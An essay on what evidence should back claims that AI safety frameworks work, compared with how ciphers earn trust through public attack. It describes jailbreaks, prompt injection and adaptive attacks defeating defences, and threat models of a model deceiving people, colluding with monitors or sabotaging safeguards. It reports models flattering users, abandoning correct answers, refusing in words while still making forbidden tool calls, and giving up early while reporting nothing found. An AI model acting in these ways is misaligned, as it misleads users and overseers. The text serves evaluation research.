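# What evidence should be required before crediting an AI safety framework as working

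## What it means to say that a safety framework works

An AI safety framework is any set of instructions, filters or organisational rules that someone claims will make an AI system safer. The system is usually a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and behind software agents that read files, send messages and run programs for people. Researchers propose safety frameworks in papers, users write them as text to paste into a chatbot, and companies publish them as policy. Since the start of 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish one. The people who write these frameworks often say that they work, but they can mean several different things by this, and the evidence needed to justify the claim depends on which one they mean.

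A prompt-level framework consists of text that the model receives, such as a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and comes before the user's conversation. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tests several defences, including a short prompt-level one called Prompt Sandwiching. With this defence, when a model has to read material from an untrusted source, such as a web page or an email, the developer repeats the user's request after the material so that the model does not lose track of the request.

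A policy-level framework is a company's written rules for when a model counts as dangerous and what safeguards must then be in place. One example is the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, now in version 3.4, which Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, describes as a voluntary framework for mitigating catastrophic risks. Safeguards, rather than the rules themselves, block harmful content. One such safeguard is a classifier, a separate AI system that checks inputs or outputs and stops those it classifies as harmful.

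### Attackers, attacks and breaks

Much of the vocabulary comes from computer security. A threat model specifies who the attacker is, what they know and can do, and what outcome they want. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who prompts a model so that it gives output its safeguards should block. In a prompt injection, someone else plants text in material the model will read to make it act against the user, for instance by leaking private data. A defence against jailbreaks may do nothing against prompt injection, so a claim of resistance to attack cannot be tested until it specifies the kind of attack.

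Whether a defence holds also depends on the attacker's access to the model. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can inspect the model's inner workings, those who see only the numerical scores it gives to possible outputs, and those who see only the finished text. They allow all of them a large computing budget, because otherwise an attack might fail only for lack of computing power, which would not show that the defence holds.

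A break is a result that refutes a security or safety claim under its stated threat model. The definition specifies the threat model because threat models leave things out. Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, gives the example of seL4, a small operating-system core. Its developers proved that it kept secrets from leaking, with 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. Spectre, an attack that appeared four years later, recovers secrets from small differences in how long a processor takes to run a program. The theorem still held because it did not cover timing, but seL4 did not have the broader security that people had inferred from it.

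A static test uses a fixed list of known attacks. In an adaptive attack, someone who knows how a defence works designs the attack to defeat it. Either way, the tester usually reports an attack success rate, which can be the share of attempts that succeed or the share of harmful goals reached. The two rates can differ greatly. Someone who needs fifty attempts to reach a single goal has succeeded on 2% of attempts and 100% of goals.

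### Four claims about a policy

Someone who says that a safety framework works may mean only that the company has published it. Anyone can check that, and can also grade the text. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades frameworks criterion by criterion, and gives one company's framework 10% for how clearly it states the assumptions its safeguards depend on. A low grade like this is useful criticism of the document, but even a high grade would not show whether anyone at the company acts on it.

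Whether a company follows its safety framework is a question about its conduct. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework under which it would assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including cyber offence and loss of human control. In September, a nonprofit watchdog, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI had published no tiers with any of its three major releases since May. The company replied that it was "confident" in its compliance, and it had assessed the models under a different internal framework. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's staff skipped the tiers or assigned them without publishing them.

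A company can also improve its compliance record by promising less. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, on balance favours honesty about constraints over commitments that a company will not follow in practice. That seems right, but it means that perfect compliance does not show how much protection the rules provide.

Saying that a framework works can also mean that its safeguards stop what they should. A developer could keep every promise in its policy and still rely on a filter that any practised attacker can get past. Someone has to attack the filter to find out whether it holds. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) makes a similar distinction when explaining that SB 53 relies on companies to design and disclose their practices, and gives government bodies the job of verifying whether those practices are effective.

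The most ambitious claim is that harm is lower than it would be without the framework. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) shows how hard this is to test, even for everyday measures such as password rules. Suppose one group of people adopts a measure, another does not, and both suffer the same amount of harm. The measure's defenders can say that it is a second line of defence, like lifeboats, and helps only when something else has failed. They can say that attackers found an easier route. They can also say that the attack is rare: if it hits one user in a million each year, a study would probably have to follow millions of users for several years to detect any effect. Any of these answers may be correct, but if they are always available, no result can count against the measure. Herley therefore proposes that advocates state beforehand the conditions under which a difference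 should appear.

Policies like Anthropic's aim to prevent catastrophes, so evaluators cannot wait for statistics on how often those catastrophes occur. A safeguard may also do exactly what its designers intended and still leave total harm unchanged, if would-be attackers switch to another company's model.

### Three claims about a prompt

In the weakest sense, a prompt "works" if the model repeats it. A user pastes in a set of rules, asks the model what its rules are, and gets them back, perhaps with an assurance that it will obey them. This is evidence that the model can restate text it has just received, and of very little else.

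To show that the model behaves differently with the prompt, someone has to run the same requests with and without it and compare the results. A good result may be all a user needs for many purposes, such as a more cautious tone or fewer careless errors, but it does not show that the difference would persist if an attacker tried to undo it.

Nasr and colleagues tested two defences against prompt injection, Prompt Sandwiching and Spotlighting, on AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents. In Spotlighting, the developer marks the trusted text with special delimiters and tells the model to attend to it. The benchmark's static attacks had success rates as low as 1%. When the team ran an automated search that adapted its attacks to each defence, the rate rose above 95% for both. The static results were accurate, but a developer who relied on them alone would have wrongly concluded that the defences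 worked.

### Claims that an observation could refute

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is supported only by tests it might have failed, and that a good theory "forbids certain things to happen". Popper (1962), in *Popper’s Account of Scientific Theories*, recalls describing a case to the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919 that did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained it easily, though he had never seen the child. Popper came to see this ease as the theory's weakness, since no conceivable behaviour would have counted against it. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, predicted that the sun would deflect starlight, and the eclipse observations of 1919 could have contradicted that prediction.

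No result could refute the claim that "this framework promotes responsible behaviour". If the model refuses a request, the refusal can be called responsible, and if it answers, the answer can be called responsible because it respects the user's judgement. By contrast, a single prompt that yields six answers would refute the claim that "no single prompt yields answers to more than half of these ten questions". Even people who agree on little else about AI could accept that refutation, provided that someone defined in advance what counts as an answer.

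*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) makes a claim of roughly this form, and its results show how small differences in wording decide what a result refutes. A team at Anthropic guarded a Claude model with classifiers, set ten forbidden questions, and offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on most harmful requests in a domain (the exact threshold varies from study to study). No submitted report answered all ten questions at even half the detail an unguarded model would give. When the team required similar detail, no participant answered more than six. Six is a majority, but the team counted answers per participant, and a participant may have used several prompts, so the figure doesn't show whether any single prompt worked on most of the questions.

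Vague conditions can make a claim untestable even if it looks testable. Herley's example is the phrase "given a sufficiently motivated attacker", which is so vague that nobody can ever show the condition was met. A claim can also be precise but trivial. "The model refuses these fifty prompts" is easy to refute if false, but it gives little assurance about any other prompt.

Popper observed that admirers of a refuted theory can always rescue it by adding an assumption or reinterpreting it, but that this lowers its scientific standing. The equivalent in security is to declare that a successful attack was outside the threat model. That objection is fair if the developer wrote down the exclusion before the attack. Otherwise, the original claim failed and the developer has replaced it with a narrower one.

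### What failed attacks support

Herley points out that people can observe that a system is insecure, for example when an attack succeeds, but no observation shows that it is secure. Even after a thousand attacks fail, one that nobody has tried may work.

Attackers' failure to break a safeguard is some evidence that it works. In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2026) argues that data support a hypothesis only if they agree with it and there is a high probability that it would have done worse on the test if it were false. The strength of the evidence for a safeguard therefore depends on how likely these attackers were to find a flaw if there was one.

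The strength of the evidence from failed attacks depends on how likely each attacker was to find a flaw. Suppose a flaw exists and each attacker, working independently, has probability *p* of finding it. The chance that *n* attackers all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With fifty attackers and *p* = 0.1, that chance is about 0.5%, so fifty failures would be strong evidence against a flaw that easy to find. With *p* = 0.01, it is about 60%, and fifty failures would be very weak evidence. If all fifty attackers work from the same published list of attacks, they are not independent, and their failures are little more evidence than one failure would be.

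The number of attackers or hours is hard to interpret without knowing who the attackers were, what access they had and which methods they used. Their failures support only a claim about similar attackers making a similar effort with similar methods. Sharma and colleagues make a claim close to this when they conclude that their participants did not find a universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 estimated hours of attempts, which is weaker than concluding that none exists.

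Small systems can be an exception. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a function that accepts only a finite set of inputs can in principle be tested on all of them. Language models have far too many possible inputs for this. If a model's vocabulary holds 100,000 word fragments, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts just twenty fragments long.

Evaluators can also make too much of a break. In *The worst truism in information security*, Gaynor disputes the habit of calling a system insecure because it contains a single vulnerability. Every system of significant size has vulnerabilities, so using the word this way doesn't distinguish good systems from bad ones. Böhme compares defences to fishing nets, which are useful even though some fish slip through every net. He recommends responding to a break by repairing both the system and the method that missed the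 flaw, then looking for the next flaw.

Whether a leak of harmful information shows that a safeguard failed depends on what its developer claimed it would prevent. Participants in Anthropic's test extracted some harmful information. Sharma and colleagues had aimed to prevent universal jailbreaks because, they argue, a non-expert attempting something dangerous needs reliable, detailed answers to the great majority of many questions. Under that threat model, one leaked answer is a defect but doesn't show that the safeguard failed, though it would refute a promise that nothing harmful would get through.

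### Average case and worst case

Many safety tests measure an average. The tester samples typical uses, counts the failures and estimates how often the product will fail. This works for accidents because nobody is deliberately looking for the product's weak points. It is also the right way to measure false positives, the harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. Sharma and colleagues found that an improved version of their classifiers raised the refusal rate on Claude's ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. That average is a fair guide to what ordinary users will experience, since they aren't trying to trigger the filter.

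In an automated test in the same study, the guarded model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts held out for evaluation, against 14% without classifiers. That is a large improvement on average, but attackers look for the attempts that get through. If a safeguard lets through 5% of attempts and an attacker makes a hundred independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. Assuming independence may overstate the attacker's chances, since a hundred variants of a bad idea may all fail together, or understate them, since real attackers learn from each refusal.

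A worst-case claim concerns the best attack an opponent can find, however rare that attack would be in a random sample. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence should therefore be tested against attackers who adapt to its design, without artificial limits on their computing budget, much as cryptographers expect skilled outsiders to attack a published cipher. A static test instead uses attacks chosen before the defence is finalised, and the defender may have seen them.

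The opponent can also be the model itself. The company framework that scored 10% for its stated assumptions does list ways in which a model might undermine its own safeguards, by deceiving people, colluding with the models that oversee it, or planting vulnerabilities in the safeguards' code. A model that did any of this would exploit weak points as a human attacker does, so a sample of its ordinary behaviour would be poor evidence of what it does when it finds one.

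## How a cipher earns trust

A cipher turns a message into text that nobody can read without a secret key. Cipher designers have always had to assume that opponents will look for the weakest point. Over about 140 years, cryptographers have settled on a way to decide when to rely on a cipher. They publish the design, state what they assume an attacker can do, and let skilled outsiders try to break it.

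### Kerckhoffs's principle

In *La cryptographie militaire* (January 1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs complained that French professors were recommending ciphers for war that any moderately experienced codebreaker could break in under an hour. He blamed this partly on a lack of serious work on codebreaking. In one of his examples, an enciphered dispatch reached the War Ministry on a Sunday during the Russo-Turkish war, while the official in charge of the ciphers was away. The minister asked his son, a staff officer, to try it without the key, and the son read it within a few hours.

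Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher. The one now named after him is that the system must not require secrecy and must do no harm if it falls into enemy hands. By "secrecy" he meant secrecy of the tables, dictionaries and devices that make up the system. The correspondents still keep the key secret, and they can change it. He set this requirement because an army has to give its cipher to many officers, and any battle may leave one of their codebooks with the enemy. The army then has to replace the whole system if security depends on the codebook, but only the key if security depends on the key alone, though Kerckhoffs warned that even changing the key is hard during a campaign.

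The principle requires designers to work as if their method were public. Petitcolas, who hosts the essay online, notes that it does not require anyone to publish the method. A government can therefore follow the principle with a secret cipher. Kerckhoffs went further in his advice to the ministry. He wanted it to accept only a system that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy. Designing a cipher as if its method were public protects against a leak, and publishing the method also lets outsiders look for flaws.

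### Schneier's law

Designers need those other people because designers are poor judges of their own work. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Schneier's Law* that anyone, from amateur to expert, "can create an algorithm that he himself can't break". Charles Babbage had made much the same observation in 1864. Schneier objects when a designer takes his failure to break his own cipher as evidence that it is strong. The designer will probably overlook the same flaws when attacking the cipher as he did when building it, so his test had little chance of finding them.

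A reader's comment under Schneier's post quotes Philip Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP. As a student, Zimmermann devised a scheme that he thought even governments could not crack. Years later he found it in introductory textbooks, where breaking it was a homework exercise.

One expert review is better evidence, but still weak. Schneier's *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis* describes a client with no cryptographic training who insisted on designing his own cipher. Schneier's company broke it in a day. The client fixed it, and the company broke the new version in two days. If the company had not checked the fix, the client could have truthfully said that experts had examined his cipher and that he had fixed every flaw they found.

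Schneier also thinks that people who call a system secure should first show what they have broken themselves. This is a sensible way to choose which designs to study, since there are many more designs than good analysts. But a designer's record doesn't show that a new design is secure, since experts' ciphers fail too.

### What counts as a break

Outsiders can only test a cipher if everyone agrees on what it means to break it. Cryptographers define this with a game between an attacker and a challenger, who holds the key. In a common version for encryption, the attacker can have messages of their choice encrypted, which cryptographers call a chosen-plaintext attack. The game has five steps:

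1. The challenger picks a key at random and keeps it secret.
2. The attacker sends any messages they like, and the challenger returns each one encrypted.
3. The attacker picks two different messages of equal length and sends both.
4. The challenger tosses a fair coin to choose one of the two, encrypts it and returns the result.
5. The attacker may ask for more encryptions, including of the same two messages, and then guesses which one the challenger chose.

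An attacker who learns nothing from the encrypted text will still guess correctly half the time. The attacker's advantage is therefore the distance of their success probability from one half:

advantage = |Pr[correct guess] − ½|

Someone who is right 60% of the time has an advantage of 0.1. So does someone who is right 40% of the time, because they could reverse every answer. (Some textbooks double the advantage so that it runs from 0 to 1.) The scheme meets its goal if every attacker within stated limits on computing time and requests has a negligible advantage.

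This definition favours the attacker, who does not have to find the key or read an unknown message. A scheme that always encrypts the same message in the same way fails, because the attacker can request an encryption of one of the two messages and compare it with the ciphertext they were given. The strictness matters in practice because an enemy who knows that an order is either "attack" or "retreat" only needs to tell the two apart.

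The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is a building block for such schemes. It scrambles blocks of 128 bits under a key of 128, 192 or 256 bits. In the corresponding game, the attacker submits blocks and must tell whether the answers come from AES with a random key or from a random reshuffling of all possible blocks.

An attacker can always find a cipher's key by trying every possible one. AES-128 has 2¹²⁸ keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so an attacker who tries *t* of them finds the right one with probability *t*/2¹²⁸. No cipher with keys of this length can prevent that. Under a stated threat model, a break is an attack that does clearly better than this exhaustive search with the same resources.

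An attack faster than exhaustive search counts even if nobody could carry it out. Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger (2011), in *Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES*, published the first such attack to recover a full AES-128 key, and later refinements have improved on it only slightly. The 2011 attack takes about as much work as 2¹²⁶·¹ encryptions. With the same effort, exhaustive search would find the key about 27% of the time. A billion machines that each tested a trillion keys a second would take about 11 billion years to try every key and about 3 billion to complete this attack.

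In their conference slides, Bogdanov and colleagues joked that AES-128 should become AES-126. It is debatable whether a gain this small makes the attack "clearly" better than brute force, especially since it still does some work for every possible key. Nobody had to stop using AES because of it. Cryptographers record such results because attacks tend to improve, and a weakness that nobody can exploit today may become exploitable later.

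### The AES competition

AES came out of an open competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 1997, NIST invited anyone to nominate a cipher. It accepted fifteen candidates in 1998, published the designs and asked cryptographers to analyse them. After a first round of comments, it chose five finalists for a second round of public analysis. The designers of rival ciphers had a motive to find flaws in each other's work. NIST also treated every paper proposed for its third AES conference as an official comment.

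The second round closed in May 2000. In October NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. NIST published a draft standard in February 2001 and took comments for another 90 days. The final standard appeared on 26 November 2001, and NIST then began to test whether products implemented it correctly. A product can implement a weak cipher perfectly, so passing those tests doesn't show that the cipher itself is strong, which the competition had evaluated.

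NIST judged all five finalists secure enough and chose Rijndael as AES for its overall combination of security, performance and flexibility. In 2001, AES had about three years of public analysis behind it. Much of today's confidence in it comes from the 25 years since, during which cryptographers all over the world have been trying to break the same cipher.

### SIKE and Rainbow

NIST later used a similar procedure to find replacements for the public-key systems that a large quantum computer could break. Two candidates that had reached the late stages were broken in 2022.

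Rainbow was a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who wrote a message. Its basic design dated from 2005, and by early 2022 it was one of three finalists for signatures. That February, the cryptographer Ward Beullens published an attack on the smallest version from Rainbow's second-round submission. The attack recovered a secret key in an average of 53 hours on an ordinary laptop.

SIKE, a method for agreeing on a shared key, rested on a design from 2011. In July 2022, NIST advanced it to a fourth round of study. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke the smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core, and the largest in less than a day. They used a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani had published in 1997, before SIKE was designed, but that no one studying the scheme had connected to it.

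Rainbow survived for 17 years and SIKE's design for 11 before they were broken, which was evidence of strength but not proof. Far fewer people had studied either scheme than had studied AES. The word "prove" is too strong in Schneier's statement that years of analysis by the best cryptographers are the only way to prove that nobody else can break a cipher.

The procedure still worked, because neither scheme had become a standard. Anyone with a computer could run the attacks and check that they recovered the keys, so nobody had to argue about whether the schemes were broken.

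### The attacks that AI found in 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a better attack on HAWK, a signature scheme in the third round of a newer NIST competition. HAWK had come through two rounds of expert review over two years. The model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. Its supervisor had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, the regular grids of points in many dimensions on which HAWK depends. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would permit an attack if it could be found efficiently, and Mythos found such a symmetry after they had left open whether anyone could.

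For HAWK-256, a deliberately small version, the expected number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. For the larger versions, The Hacker News (2026) reports that the estimated number of logic-gate operations fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ for HAWK-512 and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸² for HAWK-1024. Both attacks still require more operations than anyone can carry out.

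The designers withdrew HAWK as a candidate even though nobody could run the attack against its larger versions. According to a newsletter by Qtonic Quantum, they did so 17 hours after the public announcement, though they had known of the attack since June. They could have restored the original level of security by doubling the size of the keys, but HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency.

Anthropic's other main result concerned AES-128, which repeats the same scrambling operation for ten rounds. Cryptographers attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin the full cipher has. Mythos made the best seven-round attack of its type 200 to 800 times faster. The attacker still needs encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, about 4 × 10³¹, and the attack does not work on the full ten rounds. Mythos made a larger gain against LEA, a cipher for low-power devices. Its attack on 13 of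 LEA's 24 rounds runs in under an hour on a desktop computer, whereas the best earlier attack required 2⁸⁶ operations. The full 24 rounds remain unbroken.

Some of these results are easier to check than others. The attack on HAWK-256 produces a key, and anyone can test whether the key works. The AES attack is far too large to run, so people have to check the argument on paper. Two Anthropic researchers took nearly a month to become confident in an attack that the model had found in a week.

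On 30 November, Anthropic published results that came closer to systems in use. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which NIST standardized in 2024 for key exchange and signatures, rely on structured lattices, whose algebraic regularity makes them efficient. Anthropic's model found a quantum algorithm that exploits this regularity. If *n* is the size of each structured component and the number of components stays fixed, the algorithm's running time grows as *n* to a power proportional to log *n*, which is far slower than exponential growth. However, this formula describes growth as *n* becomes very large and gives little information about the running time at any particular size.

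Anthropic had given the results to several outside cryptographers two weeks earlier. Their report, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of the standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The best earlier attacks need far fewer operations and are still impractical. The new algorithm's advantage appears as *n* grows, but the standards keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by adding components. CIRG expects the attack to improve soon, but does not know whether improved versions will threaten the standards.

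Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised current users of the standards to change nothing for now, but said cryptographers should reassess the standards' strength. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in the standards. It also called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography and for cryptographers to revisit their projections, because AI is greatly improving their analytic tools.

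The algorithm does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, because it needs more computation than already known attacks. But it undermines the broader assumption that structured lattices are as hard to attack as unstructured ones. The mathematical proofs that had seemed to offer reassurance about structured lattices are conditional. For example, a 2012 paper claimed "very strong hardness guarantees" for a problem closely related to the one behind ML-KEM, but its proof assumes that certain other lattice problems are hard. In June, Daniel Bernstein had argued on the cr.yp.to blog (2026) that no expert would now advocate relying on that assumption.

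### What past survival is worth when attackers improve

HAWK had faced two years of expert review. Elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much of the internet's traffic, dates from the 1980s, and it may now be at risk too. On 2 December 2026, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum standards.

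Nobody has published the attacks, so outsiders have had to infer them from the NSA's advice. Valsorda's *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) concludes that elliptic curves with 256-bit keys are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The computer scientist Steven Bellovin also infers that some curves are too weak in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026). He points out that the NSA still accepts RSA, an older system whose security probably depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. This suggests to him that AI has made no progress on factoring, which mathematicians have studied for about 350 years.

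A cipher's long record without a break offers less assurance when attackers suddenly get better. Suppose there is an even chance that a new cipher has a certain flaw, and that if it does, attackers have a 5% chance of finding it each year. After twenty years without a break, the probability that the flaw exists is 0.95²⁰/(1 + 0.95²⁰), or about 26%, and the chance of a break in the following year is about 1.3%. Now suppose that new tools raise the attackers' yearly chance of finding the flaw to 50%. The flaw is no more likely to exist than before, but the chance of a break in the next year rises to 13%.

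The old record is therefore still evidence about the cipher, but it is a poor guide to how long the cipher will last. A new record can build up quickly, though. In this example, one year of failure by the stronger attackers counts as much as thirteen to fourteen years of failure by the weaker ones.

This holds only if the stronger attackers really try. In Anthropic's first runs against AES, Claude gave up early and reported that there was nothing easy to find in the most-studied cipher of its kind. It found the improved attack only after a researcher repeatedly pushed it to look for something new. Someone who saw only the early reports might have concluded that a powerful new opponent had attacked AES and failed, when Claude had barely tried.

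Valsorda takes some comfort from the November results because the labs are evidently examining ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and these results were the best they found. How much comfort is justified depends on how hard the labs looked, so CIRG asks AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted attack, and how much effort they put into each.

### What the method relies on

AES suits this kind of testing partly because its specification is short. A student can read it, program it and check the result against published examples. A large language model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical parameters that nobody can read in this way, and many developers do not release them. An AI filter also has no equivalent of Kerckhoffs's key, a small, easily replaced secret on which all the security depends. A developer who publishes everything about a filter may therefore give up more security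 than a cipher designer does.

Cryptographers also have a formal goal. At the end of the indistinguishability game, the challenger reveals the coin toss, and both sides know whether the attacker guessed correctly. But people have to judge whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, and they may disagree about how harmful it must be to count as a break.

A cipher also stays fixed. AES-128 has not changed since 2001, so an attack that failed in 2005 is still evidence about it today. AI developers replace their models often and can change the filters around them at any time, so a test of one version may provide little evidence about the next. The advantage is that a developer may be able to repair a filter in days, while replacing a cipher takes much longer. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the middle of 2027, which they describe as an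 aggressive acceleration.

Finally, the method works best when attacks are safe to publish. Nobody was relying on HAWK, so Anthropic could release its attack, with working code, without endangering anyone. But if someone publishes a jailbreak for a model that millions of people use, readers can try it the same day. Companies that pay outsiders to attack their safeguards therefore have reason to keep successful attacks private.

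Cryptographers now face this difficulty themselves. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI write that systems earn trust "by surviving repeated attempts to break them", but also that they will not publish the methods behind the weaknesses they have found. Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) defends this kind of careful disclosure, as long as it does not slow the research itself. This caution is probably right, because internet traffic is at stake. But while the methods stay secret, most cryptographers cannot check the attacks or find out whether the curves that the NSA still accepts would resist them.

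## Safety prompts judged by their own authors

People who write safety prompts, unlike cryptographers, often report only their own trials. An author drafts a page of principles, pastes it into a chatbot, talks with the model for an hour and posts that it followed the principles, declined a few bad requests and called the framework an important advance. Schneier's law applies here too, because authors mostly test for failures they have already thought of. Unlike a cipher, a chatbot can also mislead its tester by saying that the test went well.

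### Trials without a comparison

Developers train most chatbots to refuse harmful requests, so a refusal that follows a safety prompt may have nothing to do with the prompt. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of some set of requests without a safety prompt and to 4% with a good one. A test of five requests will then produce no harmful answers 59% of the time without the prompt and 82% of the time with it. That result is only about 1.4 times as likely with the prompt as without it, so it is very weak evidence that the prompt works.

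Authors also choose which conversations to show. Someone who runs fifty and posts the best five can make almost any prompt look good. This can happen without dishonesty, because an author who rewrites the prompt after each bad answer will tend to remember the final version's successes and treat the earlier failures as drafts. Authors usually write the test requests too, and these tend to be cases where the prompt's rules are clearest.

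Few authors say beforehand what would count as a failure. A model can do more than answer or refuse, and *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) sorts responses into six kinds, including asking for clarification and offering a safe alternative. Without a fixed rule, an author can count a clarifying question as a success whether the request was dangerous or harmless.

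### Praise from the model

In 2025, so many people came to the online forum LessWrong with ideas developed in long chatbot conversations that its members wrote guidance for them. *So You Think You’ve Awoken ChatGPT* lists signs that a conversation has gone wrong. One is that the user and the chatbot have discovered a new framework for AI alignment, "often involving evolution or recursion".

The post attributes the problem to how developers train chatbots. A model first learns to predict text, which makes it very good at inferring things about a writer from small clues. Developers then train it on people's ratings of its replies, which rewards it for giving people what they like. The resulting model can infer what a user hopes to hear and say it, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. If a user writes like a scientist close to a breakthrough, the model replies as an excited assistant would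 to such a scientist, whether or not the idea is any good.

According to the post, asking the model to be "brutally honest" does not solve this, because it then criticises everything. The logic seems right, because a review is informative only if good and bad ideas get different reviews. But the post's claim that chatbots praise nearly everything coherent is based on its author's experience, not an experiment.

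A companion post by the forum member eggsyntax, *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, recommends a quick check. The user gives the idea to a different model that has no memory of earlier conversations, without revealing whose idea it is, and decides in advance how much weight to give the answer. The post advises against taking a critical answer back to the original chatbot, which will probably explain the criticism away.

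Asking a second model to review a safety prompt can catch a bad idea early, but the review doesn't test whether the prompt works. The post therefore treats its next step as more important, which is to state a specific hypothesis, publish its predictions, and run an experiment that could prove it wrong. A commenter objected that scientists do plenty of good work without a hypothesis, such as observational studies. However, saying that a prompt makes a model safer is already a claim about cause and effect.

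### What models report about themselves

Some authors ask the model how it will behave under the prompt and treat its answer as a finding. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested how well such answers predict behaviour. It measured how often 12 models behaved in certain ways across nine evaluations and compared those rates with the models' own predictions of them.

In one evaluation of sycophancy, researchers recorded how often a model abandoned correct exam answers in each subject after the user pushed back. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would do so 0% of the time in every subject, but it abandoned some correct answers, and did so more often in some subjects than in others.

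Across all nine evaluations, the correlation between the rates models predicted for their own behaviour and the measured rates was 0.04, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. It rose to 0.24 when the models could see the exact test questions. When Blandfort and Pawar asked the same models about "capable AI agents in general" instead, the answers predicted each model's behaviour slightly better, at 0.28. The models' answers seem to contain some information about how AI systems behave in general, but very little about how they differ from one another. For harmful behaviours, the models gave rates for themselves that were about 15 percentage points lower than those they gave for a generic AI agent.

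A model's own report of its caution is no better as evidence. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), human raters could see stable differences in how guarded the models were, but the models' ratings of their own guardedness correlated at −0.14 with the human ratings.

The best evidence that models can predict their own behavior concerns refusals, which matter most to someone writing a safety prompt. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, then sent the same requests in fresh conversations. The models predicted correctly 80% to 96% of the time. Gondil did not check whether another model could have predicted the refusals equally well, so the models may have relied on general knowledge of what chatbots refuse. Accuracy also fell to between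 56% and 79% on requests that a model refused only some of the time, where a safety prompt has the most room to make a difference.

A model with tools can refuse a request and still carry it out. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models access to mock systems, such as a database of patient records, and made requests that the models should have refused without touching the data. Even when the system prompt told the models to check that each action was authorised, they refused in words but made the forbidden tool call anyway in 219 cases, which an author reading only the conversation would have counted as successes.

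### What the text of a prompt shows

A reader can also judge a prompt by its wording, without running it. Governments have begun to treat system prompts as evidence in this way. A US executive order of July 2025 lets companies that sell language models to federal agencies disclose their system prompts to help show that the models are ideologically neutral. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give a model's evaluators its system prompt.

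*Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviews 287 papers that make claims about what prompt instructions achieve, and finds that the claims often conflict. Some studies report that stating a value in the prompt reduces unsafe output. In others, models break explicit rules, lose track of instructions in long conversations, or follow a user's instruction over a system prompt that should take priority. The European approach fares somewhat better in the paper's comparison, because evaluators receive the prompt to help them test the model. The American guidance does not specify how to test what a disclosed prompt does. Neumann and colleagues warn of a "compliance illusion", in which a prompt appears to satisfy a principle but the system does not follow it.

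The same three researchers make the argument more directly in *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* (2026). A system prompt shows what its developer wants the model to do, but its effect depends on the model, the task and the rest of the conversation. People read an instruction such as "be truthful" with a shared social understanding of truthfulness, while a model responds to statistical patterns from its training. A company can also write an exemplary prompt while shaping the model's behaviour by other means, such as further training. A regulator who approves the wording therefore certifies only the developer's intent.

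*AISPA* (2026) takes a more favourable view of reading prompts. It proposes that developers submit system prompts to independent auditors before release, and that the public be able to see which products passed. Auditors could certainly find some problems this way. They wouldn't need an experiment to object to a prompt that tells a chatbot to keep users talking at the expense of their interests. But good wording is much weaker evidence of safety than bad wording is of harm. An auditor who finds no harmful instruction has ruled out one cause of harm, and users would probably take a public certificate to mean more than that.

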